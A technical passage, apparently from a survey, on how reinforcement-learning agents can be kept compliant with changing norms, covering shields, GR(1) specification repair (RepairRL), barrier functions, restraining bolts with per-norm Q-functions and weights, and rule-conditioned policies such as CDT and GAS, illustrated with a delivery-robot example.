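In their experiments, a robot moved around random grids of 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells with walls. They first trained it to collect as much reward as possible, then required it to keep visiting a marked region, and recorded 100,000 steps on each of 383 grids. For comparison, they made the trained policy slightly more random so that the robot would eventually wander into the region. When the two earned similar rewards, the shielded robot visited the region far more often than the randomized one. Extra randomness never raised visits above a very low level. A higher γ produced more visits and less reward, especially when the region was far from the rewards.

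They also shielded a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield was meant to make it land on the pad, and they present the outcome as recordings.

The grid experiments measure how γ affects a robot with a fixed goal. Anand and colleagues also provide an interactive demonstration of changing goals, in which a user adds walls and target cells while the robot moves. It shows that such updates work on small grids, but provides little evidence of how well the method would work with a city map and dozens of norms.

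### Rewriting the rules when an assumption fails

Shields also become outdated when the world turns out to differ from the model, even if the norms stay the same. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents RepairRL. When this happens, RepairRL rewrites the specification and builds a new shield from it.

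Their specifications are written in GR(1) (generalised reactivity of rank 1), a part of temporal logic, and have the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the agent meets these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees may each include starting conditions, rules about single steps and conditions that must hold again and again. Building a controller for a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas for temporal logic in general the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

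Their first example is a pump in a mine. The agent decides at each step whether to run the pump, and the specification has four parts:

- Guarantee 1: if the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
- Guarantee 2: if there is methane, the pump is off at the next step, because it could cause an explosion.
- Assumption 1: if the pump runs for two steps in a row, the water is no longer high afterwards.
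- Assumption 2: high water and methane never occur together.

If they do occur together, the agent cannot satisfy both guarantees, and the original shield has no defined behaviour. RepairRL then proceeds as follows:

1. A checker compares each step with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, it pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. Here, it can simply delete assumption 2.
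3. A synthesis program checks whether the agent can still meet all the guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield, and the repair ends.
4. If not, the synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees. This may take several rounds.
5. The synthesis program builds a shield for the weakened specification, and the agent resumes.

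In the mine, guarantee 1 becomes "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump runs at the next step".

According to Georgescu and colleagues, a sound repair produces new assumptions that are consistent with what happened and new guarantees that the agent can meet whenever those assumptions hold. It can only weaken the old assumptions and guarantees, so everything that satisfied them also satisfies the new ones. It also ensures that the agent's current state is inside the new winning region, so the agent has a permitted action when it resumes.

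These shields also handle goals that the agent must reach repeatedly, by blocking any action after which the environment could prevent the agent from ever reaching such a goal. If the delivery robot's specification includes reaching the customer, waiting in the corridor no longer counts as winning, so the shield blocks the left turn again. But the shield only ensures that the robot can still reach the customer. It would let the robot drive up and down the street for ever, whereas the shields of Anand and colleagues would eventually make it go to the door.

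In the mine experiment, the agents trained for 200,000 steps in a simulation where high water and methane never coincided. Georgescu and colleagues then tested them in a version where the two could coincide. The rewards are negative because pumping uses energy and high water incurs a penalty.

| Controller | Test episodes that met the repaired guarantees | Average reward | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
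| Trained agent without a shield | 0% | −672 | – |
| Trained agent with the original shield | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Trained agent with RepairRL | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | – |

When no action met both guarantees, the original shield let the agent do whatever it proposed, so every episode contained a violation. RepairRL complied throughout and lost little reward. The fixed controller also complied, but it earned much less reward because it could not plan its pumping around energy prices. The success rate measures compliance with the repaired guarantees. No controller could have met the original ones when water and methane coincided.

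The second experiment used the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test it used two per step once the level had fallen to 48 of 64 units. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield, but never with RepairRL or with a shield that had allowed for the faster rate from the start. The average rewards in the last two cases were 59 and 76, a difference within the margin of error. Both agents had earned more than 200 in training, and Georgescu and colleagues concede that the agents might need retraining to play well again.

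Repairs also take time, and the agent stands idle while the programs work. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the exchange between the programs can become a bottleneck if specifications are large or repairs are frequent. This delay is a problem for agents that cannot stop safely, such as a car on a motorway.

### Who decides which requirement gives way

RepairRL can weaken a guarantee without asking anyone, which Georgescu and colleagues count among its advantages. One can object that a program then decides which safety rule to relax. In the mine, logic alone does not determine which guarantee to weaken, since weakening guarantee 2 would also make the specification achievable. The pump would then run in methane, which Georgescu and colleagues consider highly dangerous, so they weaken guarantee 1 instead. The four rules do not mention this danger, so someone has to supply that information.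 Alchourrón and Makinson found the same choice in legal codes, where a ranking of the norms has to settle which one to give up.

In defense of automatic repair, Georgescu and colleagues argue that it relaxes a guarantee only after the synthesis program has established that the agent can no longer meet all of them. By then, the agent would break at least one guarantee even if the specification stayed the same. In the mine experiment, for example, the original shield broke the methane rule because it had no instructions for the situation. The researchers also argue that the repaired rules are short, readable logical formulas, so engineers can see what changed and why.

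The checker does not repair every problem automatically. In one version of the mine, high water must always eventually clear, which is possible only if methane disappears for two consecutive steps again and again. No observation can refute this assumption, because methane might still disappear later, however long it has persisted. The checker therefore warns the engineers and leaves the specification unchanged.

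Their defence is convincing for the moment of failure, when the agent has to act and nobody may be available to choose the action. It is less convincing afterwards, because the weakened rule stays in force until someone reverses it. A readable formula lets an engineer discover that a rule has changed, but gives them no say beforehand.

Georgescu and colleagues designed the Seaquest experiment so that no guarantee would have to be weakened. The submarine could reach every diver even with the faster oxygen loss, so the repair only had to weaken an assumption. The mine is therefore the main test of a weakened guarantee.

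Engineers could limit the program's discretion by ranking the guarantees in advance and marking some as fixed. If no repair is possible within those limits, the agent would have to stop and call for a person, which works only where stopping is safe.

RepairRL is of limited use for ordinary norm updates because it never adds or tightens a rule. An engineer who wants to ban robots from the park must edit the specification and build a new shield. If the new ban made the rest of the specification unachievable, the repair procedure could help by identifying a rule to weaken, but the experiments did not test this use.

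### Barrier functions and reachable sets

Dividing space into a grid becomes impractical for machines with many joints or motors, so control engineers often describe safety with a continuous function instead. A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is at least 0 in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. A filter then permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. If h is the delivery robot's distance from the park in metres and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, and at up to 0.5 from 1 metre away. At the boundary it may not move towards the park at all. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted speed.

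When the city moves the park boundary, the engineer changes h, and the filter applies the new limit at the next control step. The update takes almost no computation, but the guarantee depends on the robot always having an action that satisfies the condition. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, so h must account for its speed as well as its distance from the boundary. Two barrier functions can also conflict, as the two shields did at the passage. On a narrow path between a park and a cycle lane, one condition may require the robot to steer left while the other requires it to steer right.

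Reachability analysis avoids this by computing the continuous counterpart of the winning region. For each state, it finds the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible and disturbances are as bad as possible. The system can stay safe forever from any state where this margin is at least 0. The usual numerical method stores these margins on a grid, which again limits its use, because a grid with 100 points per dimension needs a million values for three dimensions and a trillion for six.

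After a new prohibition is added, the program can start from the lower of the old margin and the margin for the new rule alone, then correct it downwards until it stops changing. This is the same shortcut as intersecting two shields, then eliminating states. After a rule is repealed, starting from the old margin is safe but can leave the result stricter than necessary.

Finding only the states that the system can reach within a limited time takes less computation but, as Corsi and colleagues point out, has the same limit as a k-step plan. Georgescu and colleagues add that barrier functions and reachability analysis both depend on an accurate model of how the system moves.

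An instruction in ordinary language, such as "keep off the wet floor", can serve as an update if some component converts it into an area on the robot's map. The filter or reachability program then treats that area like any other forbidden region. The guarantee covers only the marked area, so if the component marks the wrong patch of floor, the robot will reliably avoid that patch but may still drive over the wet floor.

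## Keeping a separate value estimate for each norm

Rule checkers, planners and shields correct a policy from outside, so none of them can undo a penalty that the agent learned in training. That requires changing how the agent stores what it learns. If the agent keeps the expected task reward and the expected violations of each norm in separate tables, an engineer can later remove a norm's penalty by leaving its table out of the sum. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna developed this approach from a technique called the restraining bolt.

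### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) takes its name from the Star Wars device that keeps a droid obedient. It considers an authority that wants to restrain a reinforcement-learning agent built by someone else, when the agent's inputs leave out the facts that matter to the authority. Its example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party and knows only where the items and the guests are. The authority wants each guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. These rules depend on the guests' ages and on what each guest has already received.

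The bolt has a list of temporal formulas, each with a reward, and access to facts that the agent lacks. It runs a monitor for each formula, adds the reward when the formula is true, and gives the agent the monitors' states as extra inputs. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning then work, because the monitors restore the Markov assumption. The method doesn't require a description of how the agent's inputs relate to the authority's, but someone has to choose the size of the extra rewards, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave that choice outside the scope of their paper.

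Rewarding compliance works badly for conditional norms, as the pedestrian crossing showed. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives an example in which no reward has the desired effect. A merchant crosses a map with a dangerous area, a tree and a rock, and must not take wood from the tree. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells at the market, with a discount factor of 0.9. The restraining bolt adds a reward r for every step that does not break the rule. The merchant prefers to leave the tree alone only if r exceeds 103.1. But r must be below 60.0, or the merchant will not prefer finishing its journey to staying in the dangerous area for 15 steps, where it collects r for each hopeless attempt to escape.

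Normative restraining bolts avoid this by penalising violations instead. In the merchant's case, any penalty above 103.1 works, because staying in the dangerous area no longer earns anything. A permission becomes a formula with a positive reward of the same size, which cancels the penalty when the exception applies. Neufeld and colleagues still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In one test they settled on 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack.

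### One Q-function for each norm

With these bolts, Q-learning still merges all penalties into one total per action. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, which treat the task and each norm as separate objectives. The agent learns a Q-function Q_R for the task reward and, for each norm i, a Q-function Qᵢ for the expected discounted number of violations. After each training step, the agent updates Q_R with the task reward, and updates Qᵢ with 1 if the step violated norm i and with 0 otherwise. It chooses the action that maximises

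Q_R(s, a) − Σᵢ rᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where rᵢ is the norm weight. The monitors are part of the state s, as in the earlier bolts.

A third map for the delivery robot shows what the tables contain. Turning right at the start leads to the customer and earns 5. Turning left leads to a junction, where the robot can earn 10 by going through the park or 2 by taking a detour. The city bans robots from the park, and the ban has a weight of 9. There is no discounting.

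| Choice | Task reward | Park violations | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction: park | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| At the junction: detour | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| At the start: left | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| At the start: right | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robot turns right. The entry for turning left is 2 because a robot that obeys the ban would take the detour at the junction.

### From priorities to weights

When norms conflict, an engineer usually knows which one matters more, but not which numbers will produce the right behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues therefore start from a ranking. Their goal, which they call lexicographic, is the fewest violations in order of priority. If Vᵢ(s) is the expected discounted number of violations of norm i from state s, the definition is:

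- Π₁ contains all policies.
- Πᵢ₊₁ contains the policies in Πᵢ that have the lowest Vᵢ(s) in every state s.

A policy that remains after the last norm is a prioritised compliance policy. Task reward matters only for choosing between policies that are equal on all norms.

An agent can also apply such a ranking directly by comparing the Q-functions in order of priority. Neufeld traces this method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, to 1998 work on ranked objectives, which other researchers simplified in 2011. Ordered bolts instead use two calculations before training to turn the ranking into weights, so that the agent can learn with the usual sum.

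The first is convex hull value iteration, from *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008), which finds every policy that is best for some choice of weights. The paper's example is guinea pigs that differ in how much they like hay and carrots. Four places in a maze offer hay and carrots in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). A guinea pig that mainly wants hay should go to the first place, one that mainly wants carrots to the second, and one with balanced tastes to the third. The fourth is not the best choice for any guinea pig, so the algorithm can discard it.

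For an agent that takes many steps, the algorithm keeps a set of value vectors for each state and action. Each vector lists the task reward and the violations of each norm that would result from one way of continuing. The algorithm then repeats three operations until the sets stop changing:

1. For each possible next state, merge the sets of all actions available there and delete every vector that is not best for any weights.
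2. Multiply the remaining vectors by the discount factor and average over the next states according to their probabilities.
3. Add the task reward and violations of the current step.

On the robot's map, turning left has two vectors, (10, 1) for the park and (2, 0) for the detour, and turning right has one, (5, 0). After merging them at the start, the algorithm deletes (2, 0) because (5, 0) has a higher reward and the same number of violations.

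The second calculation is a linear program, which finds the smallest weights under which the prioritised compliance policy beats every other policy in the set. It minimises r₁ + … + r_N subject to

V*_R(s) − Σᵢ rᵢ V*ᵢ(s) ≥ V_R(s) − Σᵢ rᵢ Vᵢ(s) + ε

for every state s and every other policy, with all weights positive. The starred values belong to the prioritised compliance policy, and ε is a small positive margin.

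With ε = 0.1, the condition at the robot's start is 5 ≥ 10 − r + 0.1, so the park weight must be at least 5.1. At the junction the condition is 2 ≥ 10 − r + 0.1, so the weight must be at least 8.1. A weight of 9 satisfies both. Neufeld and colleagues point out that with a single start state, the program can be made much smaller by keeping only that state's conditions. This would give a weight of 5.1, which is enough as long as the robot never reaches the junction. If roadworks sent it there, the park would be worth 4.9 and the detour 2, so the robot would break the ban.

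### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 concerns "maximally compliant" policies, which are optimal for every norm at once. Such a policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. This follows almost directly from the definition, since each norm's Q-function counts violations. It is harder to show that such a policy exists, but Neufeld and colleagues prove this for cases where every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, a condition that rules out dilemmas.

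Theorem 4 allows dilemmas but requires a complete ranking of the norms. If the weights come from the linear program, every policy optimal for the weighted sum is a prioritised compliance policy. The proof sets the margin ε to 0, but the theorem needs a positive margin, because otherwise a policy with more violations could tie with the compliant one. The guarantee applies to a learned policy only if training has reached the optimum, the labels are correct, and the environment matches the model used to compute the weights.

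Both theorems discount future violations, so a later violation counts less. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count as 0.96 of a violation now. A policy can therefore satisfy either theorem and still accept two later violations to avoid an immediate one.

The preparation takes a lot of computation. The number of policies that are best for some weights can be as high as the number of ways to assign an action to every state. With ten states and four actions, that is about a million, and adding a monitor with three states raises it to about 10¹⁸. Many environments have far fewer. Barrett and Narayanan found only six when they tested their algorithm on a grid with two resources and two enemies.

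Convex hull value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, although the agent learns without a model. As with the planning method, an engineer who has a complete model could compute a policy directly.

### Switching a norm off and on

To suspend a norm, Neufeld and colleagues multiply its term in the sum by a switch fᵢ(t), which is 1 if norm i is in force at time t and 0 otherwise:

Q_R(s, a) − Σᵢ rᵢ fᵢ(t) Qᵢ(s, a)

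Setting the switch back to 1 restores the norm at the next step, without any new experience. The suspended norm's monitor should keep running, because all the Q-functions take its state as input. As a result, a duty that arises during the suspension is already due when the norm returns, which may not be what the legislator intended.

Suspending one norm can make the weights of the others too small. Suppose the left route on the second map, worth 7, breaks both the park ban and a noise rule, and the right route is worth 5. The linear program only requires the two weights to add up to 2.1, so it might return 1.1 for the ban and 1.0 for the noise rule. If the city then suspends the noise rule, the left route is worth 7 − 1.1 = 5.9, and the robot drives through the park although the ban is still in force. Neufeld and colleagues therefore say that the engineer may have to solve the linear program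 again with the suspended norm's weight set to 0, which in this example would raise the ban's weight to 2.1. The engineer can reuse the policies from convex hull value iteration instead of running it again.

Changing the ranking would work similarly, since the linear program could compute weights for the new order from the same policies. But the method can only add norms that were part of the preparation. The agent has no Q-function for an entirely new norm, and if that norm needs a monitor, the states change as well.

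### The merchant experiments

Neufeld and colleagues tested ordered bolts on a larger version of the merchant's map, with more than one dangerous area.

In one test, the merchant's two norms conflicted. The higher-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas, but every route to the market passed through at least one dangerous area. With only the second norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the dangerous area it could not avoid and reached the market in time. It stayed out of the other dangerous area, although the path through it offered more resources.

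The deadline was the more important norm, but its weight was only 15.5, compared with 57.5 for the ban. A weight measures how much pressure the agent needs to follow a norm, not how important the norm is. The merchant already earns money by going to the market, so the deadline presumably needs little extra weight. The ban needs more because it works against the task. Swapping the two weights to reorder the norms would therefore be a mistake.

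Finding these two weights took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used less than 256 gigabytes of memory. The calculations for the other tests were much smaller.

Another test used a contrary-to-duty obligation. The merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas, and if it was attacked in one, it had to hand over its goods. The researchers forced it to keep moving towards the market so it could not stay at home. The program returned weights of 2.9 and 67.7, a little over half of the 5 and 120 picked by hand the year before. The merchant gave up its goods in the dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the next one.

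The test of norm change began with a ban on taking wood from trees, weighted at 88.1. From step 15, a permission let the merchant take wood if it was not carrying any, and the permission's reward of 88.1 cancelled the penalty. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the permission was in force, and obeyed the ban from then on.

This is limited evidence that the method can handle updates. The paper does not say whether the agent's training already included the switch at step 15. If it did, the merchant may have learned to expect the permission, whereas a real norm update usually comes as a surprise. The change may also have been easy to handle. If the merchant was going to pass the second tree anyway, it only had to choose a different action there. A harder test would use a norm change that makes a different route worthwhile.

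### Which policy the stored values describe

The robot's third map is such a test. Suppose the city lifts the park ban, and the engineer sets the ban's weight to 0. The best choice is now to turn left and drive through the park, which earns 10. But, as with the gate on the street, the stored values still describe the old policy. The table gives a task reward of 2 for turning left, because the old policy would then take the detour. Turning right has a value of 5, so the robot turns right and misses the better route.

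A robot at the junction would choose correctly, since the table there gives 10 for the park and 2 for the detour. The update corrects the decision at the park entrance but not the decision that leads the robot there.

The 2025 paper's formula for norm change has this limitation, because all its Q-functions evaluate π*, the policy the agent learned with the norms in force. The description of training is less clear. It does not specify which next action the agent assumes when it updates each Q-function, and its notation suggests that each norm's Q-function evaluates a separate policy.

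If each Q-function gave the value of the best future for its own objective alone, turning left would have a task reward of 10, from the park, and 0 violations, from the detour. With the ban in force, the weighted sum would be 10, so the robot would turn left. At the junction it would then take the detour and earn 2 instead of 5. These values would lead to the right choice only after the repeal. Theorem 4 requires an agent that is optimal for the weighted sum, so all the Q-functions have to evaluate the same policy.

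For values of this kind, the policy improvement theorem gives a weaker guarantee. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value under some policy π, its new policy is at least as good as π in every state. This is because choosing the best action once and then following π is at least as good as following π throughout, and the same argument applies at every later step.

After a norm update, the sum with the new weights is the old policy's value under the new norms. An agent that chooses the action with the highest sum therefore does at least as well as if it had ignored the update. It can still fall short of the best policy. On the third map, it earned 5 before the repeal and still earns 5 when it could earn 10. In practice the tables hold learned estimates, so even the guarantee of doing no worse is approximate.

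The amount the agent can lose by missing the best new policy is also limited. While the ban was in force, no policy had a higher weighted sum than the old one. Repealing the ban adds 9 to a policy's sum for each entry into the park. The best new policy enters once, so its sum can exceed the old one's by at most 9, and here the difference is 5. The limit is higher for a norm with a larger weight. For the ban on taking wood, it would be 88.1 for each log.

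Restoring a suspended norm is safer. If the weights return to their original values and the tables have not changed, the agent chooses exactly as it did before the suspension, so Theorem 4 applies again.

### When recalculating the weights backfires

The policy improvement theorem applies to the weighted sum, not to each norm separately, so the robot can commit a new violation when the engineer solves the linear program again. Suppose the robot's third map also has a cycle lane from the start to the customer that earns 8, and a second norm bans robots from it. With both bans in force, the robot should turn right and earn 5, so the cycle-lane ban needs a weight of at least 3.1.

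Now the city lifts the park ban. The best policy goes through the park, earns 10 and violates nothing. Since 10 already exceeds the cycle lane's 8, a tiny positive weight for the cycle-lane ban, such as 0.01, satisfies the linear program. But in the stored tables, turning left is worth 2, turning right 5 and the cycle lane 8 − 0.01 = 7.99. The robot enters the cycle lane, breaking a ban it obeyed before the update. With the old weight of 3.1, the cycle lane would have been worth 4.9 and the robot would have stayed on the street.

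The new weights are correct for an agent that follows the new best policy, but this robot's tables do not show that policy. An engineer could avoid this error and the one in the noise example by only raising weights, never lowering them. This does not always work, though, because when norms conflict, a minor norm with a high weight can outweigh a more important one.

### Storing more than one policy

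The Q-functions for the norms are successor features, which are also used to transfer what an agent has learned from one task to another. Researchers describe each step by several features, such as "reached the customer" or "entered the park", and write the reward as a weighted sum of them. A successor feature is the expected discounted total of one feature under a policy. Multiplying these totals by new weights and adding the results immediately gives the policy's value for a new task. In the Q-functions for the norms, each feature is a violation.

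Generalised policy improvement extends the policy improvement theorem to several stored policies. For each action, the agent computes the weighted sum of the value estimates under every stored policy and keeps the highest sum. It then takes the action with the highest of these sums. For any weights, the agent does at least as well as every stored policy.

Suppose the robot also keeps the tables of a policy trained without the park ban, under which turning left has a task reward of 10 and one violation:

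| Park weight | Left, old policy | Left, policy without the ban | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 5 | left |

With two stored policies, the robot chooses correctly both before and after the repeal. It would also avoid the cycle lane in the previous example, because the park route would now be valued at 10. Storing a policy for every combination of ten norms would require 1,024 sets of tables, but an engineer could store policies for only the likely combinations. For any other combination, the agent would still do at least as well as the best stored policy.

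Convex hull value iteration goes further and finds every policy that is best for some choice of weights. Barrett and Narayanan note that an agent with these results can change its weights while running and get new optimal behaviour without relearning. Ordered bolts already use this calculation, but only to choose weights. If the agent also kept the sets of vectors for each state and action, it could find the best policy after a suspension. On the third map, it would find the vector (10, 1) under "left" and take the park route as soon as the weight was 0. However, the deployed agent would have to store all the sets, and the engineer would still need an accurate model.

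Barrett and Narayanan describe another option, a 2005 method by Natarajan and Tadepalli that also stores an agent's values as vectors. When priorities change, the agent calculates new totals and continues learning from them. On the third map, the robot would only have to learn that turning left now leads to 10. This is still retraining, but it may take much less time than training from the beginning.

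### The deep-learning version

The exact weight calculation becomes impractical in larger environments. In their 2026 version, Neufeld and colleagues train neural networks to play Pac-Man, a game for which they consider convex hull value iteration infeasible. The networks receive either 83 features of the game or images of the screen, together with the states of all the monitors.

To choose the weights, they let an optimisation program try 100 combinations for each set of norms, with each weight between 50 and 5,000. For each combination, they trained five policies and scored them with

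average reward / highest possible reward + Σᵢ b^w(i) × cᵢ

Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms, and cᵢ measures compliance, from 0 for the maximum number of violations to 1 for none. The number b, which was set to 10, controls how strongly rank matters. A very large b makes the ranking almost strict, while with b close to 1 all the norms and the task count almost equally.

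This deliberately departs from the lexicographic goal. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate that goal's weakness with a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk, so under a strict ranking the car would never drive. They found a milder form of this problem in Pac-Man. One set of norms required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reached 100 and, with lower priority, forbade eating orange ghosts. A stricter ranking slightly improved compliance with the deadline but led to many more violations of the ban.

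Tulcan's diploma thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), makes ordered bolts more flexible in another way, by linking norms to the human values behind them and permitting a violation when those values justify it.

The deep-learning agents handled some conflicts between norms well. In one test, Pac-Man had to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, while a less important norm forbade eating any ghost, so the ideal was to eat exactly one. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, missed the deadline in about 4 per cent of games and won 82 per cent. Agents trained with deep Q-networks missed the deadline in about 41 per cent and won 18 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Agents trained from images did not learn good policies for conflicting norms.

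Neufeld and colleagues also tried the new weight search on the merchant's map with ordinary Q-tables. It returned different weights from the exact method, which searches for the smallest ones, but the merchant learned the same policy. Because the new search samples only some combinations, it has no equivalent of Theorem 4.

The 2026 paper does not discuss switching norms off after training, and its design appears to rule out the method from 2025. Because the standard software for deep reinforcement learning does not support several objectives, Neufeld and colleagues returned to a single reward that includes all the penalties. The trained networks therefore have no separate term for each norm that an engineer could multiply by 0. To lift a ban, the engineer would have to retrain the network. The longest training runs, at 20 million steps, take around five hours on one processor core.

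The monitors offer a partial workaround for some norms. An engineer could suspend the noon deadline by keeping that monitor's input to the network at "nothing due". The network would then act as if no delivery were urgent, though it might still avoid collecting parcels late in the morning because it learned that doing so can lead to a penalty. The workaround fails for a plain ban such as "never eat a ghost", because the monitor has no inactive state to imitate. Neufeld and colleagues mention returning to separate objectives, this time with neural networks, as possible future work.

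## Training the agent to take its rules as an input

With separate Q-functions, the robot on the third map missed the park route after the repeal because its stored values described the policy it had learned under the ban. Engineers can avoid this by varying the rules during training and giving the agent the current rule as part of its input. The agent then learns a single policy π(a | s, c), where c is the rule in force. Training maximises its average performance over rules drawn from some distribution:

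max over π of E_c [ J(π, c) ]

Here J(π, c) is the agent's score under rule c, including any penalty for breaking it. An update changes c but not the trained weights.

On the third map, c could be a switch for the park ban. The robot would then learn two sets of values:

| Park ban | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 2 | 5 | right |
| Off | 10 | 5 | left |

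Each row describes the best policy for its own rule, so the robot makes the right choice at the start both before and after the repeal. The operator switches in Alcaraz's system work the same way. A table needs a separate set of values for every rule, whereas a neural network shares what it learns across rules and will produce an action even for a rule it wasn't trained on. Experiments are needed to determine whether that action complies with the rule.

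The form of the input limits which updates an engineer can express:

| Update | Number as input | Formula as input | Text as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow two park trips a day instead of five | yes | yes, but the formula is long | yes |
| Stay out of the park until the medicine is delivered | no | yes, if the agent knows both labels | yes |
| Keep away from playgrounds, which no earlier rule mentioned | no | no | yes |

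The table shows only what the input can express. An agent may still break a rule that its input expresses perfectly.

### A cost limit as an input

Suppose the city allows each robot at most three trips through the park per day. The robot makes ten deliveries a day on the second map, where the park route is worth 7 and the street route 5. A 2023 design, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), could learn to stay within such a limit from logs of past days, without any new driving.

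For each logged step, a program adds up the reward the robot earned and the park trips it made over the rest of that day. These totals are called the return-to-go and the cost-to-go. A sequence model, similar to those that predict the next word in a text, learns to predict the logged action from the state, the two totals and a few earlier steps.

When the model is in use, the engineer sets the initial totals. With a limit of three, the cost-to-go starts at 3 and falls to 2 after the first park trip. Once it reaches 0, the input resembles logged days on which the robot made no further park trips, so the model predicts the street. If the city lowers the limit to one, the engineer starts the next day's cost-to-go at 1.

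The engineer must also choose a reward target that is achievable within the limit. With three park trips, the robot can earn at most 3 × 7 + 7 × 5 = 56 a day. With one, it can earn at most 7 + 9 × 5 = 52. If the engineer lowers the limit but leaves the target at 56, no logged day matches both numbers, and CDT has no mechanism for prioritizing the limit over the target.

In *GAS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by estimating an achievable target. They also want the agent to combine the good parts of different runs. CDT's input includes the preceding steps, so if one logged day had a good morning and another had a good afternoon, CDT tends to copy one day or the other. On one driving task, CDT did about equally well with a memory of one step as with ten, so they left the memory out of *GAS*.

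Their method, Goal-Assisted Stitching, prepares the logs and trains the agent as follows:

1. It cuts the logged runs into shorter stretches, so a good morning is useful even if the afternoon went badly.
2. It replaces the recorded cost of each stretch with a random number between that cost and the maximum. A stretch with one park trip then also serves as an example for a limit of two or five.
3. It trains two networks, called goal functions. One estimates the highest reward achievable from the current state within the limit, and the other estimates the cost that comes with it. The policy receives both estimates as inputs.
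4. It samples the most rewarding stretches at each level of cost more often, because most logged steps have low cost and low reward.

Taking the highest reward in the logs as the target would overrate lucky runs. The goal function for reward instead minimises a lopsided squared error:

|α − 1(A < 0)| × A²

A is the logged reward minus the estimate, and the logged reward counts as 0 if the cost that came with it was too high. The term 1(A < 0) is 1 when A is negative and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.9, an estimate that is too low weighs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. If a route earned 10 in one run out of a hundred and nothing in the others, the estimate is about 0.8, while the average is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. If it earned 10 in half the runs, the estimate is 9, which is still optimistic.

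Liu and colleagues tested the method on twelve tasks with simulated robots. They set tight limits at 10, 20 and 30 per cent of each task's maximum cost and loose limits at 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The table gives averages for the eight tasks from one of their two benchmarks. A cost of 1 means the agent exactly reached its limit.

| Method | Reward, tight limits | Cost, tight limits | Reward, loose limits | Cost, loose limits |
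|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

CAPS trains several policies and switches between them according to the limit. FISOR aims for strict compliance and leaves most of the allowance unused, so it earns much less reward. Under tight limits, GAS earned almost as much reward as CDT at a much lower cost, and it made better use of loose limits. On all twelve tasks, GAS's average cost under tight limits stayed below 1, while CDT's exceeded 1 on eight.

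These averages can hide violations. On a task with a circling drone, GAS had an average cost of 0.96 under tight limits, with a standard deviation of 0.27. Costs between 0 and 1 with that average cannot have a standard deviation that large, so some of the averaged results must have exceeded the limit of 1.

Liu and colleagues tested changes of limit directly by raising the limit from 10 to 90 per cent of the maximum in steps of 10, without retraining. GAS kept its costs below the limit, while CDT exceeded it in some cases, mainly at limits under 30 per cent. Only the exact values of the limits were new in this test, because training had already drawn limits at random up to the maximum and used the same kind of cost.

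The test also provides little evidence about outright bans. A ban is a limit of 0, and the lowest limit tested was 10 per cent of the maximum. The measure, cost divided by limit, is undefined when the limit is 0.

### Several limits at once

A city may limit park trips, speeding and idling at the same time, then tighten one limit and relax another. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, designed an agent for such combinations. It also learns from logs, and it chooses each action in four steps:

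1. For each limit, a separate network, called an expert, estimates the reward that the agent can still earn. It receives only the remaining allowance for its own limit. Its estimate is a bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ².
2. Another network, the router, gives each expert a weight wᵢ, based on the current state and the share of each allowance that remains. The weights add up to 1.
3. A program multiplies the weighted curves together, which gives a new bell curve, and draws the reward target from it.
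4. A sequence model chooses an action from the recent history, the remaining allowances and the target.

The mean of the combined curve is

μ = Σᵢ (wᵢ μᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σᵢ (wᵢ / σᵢ²)

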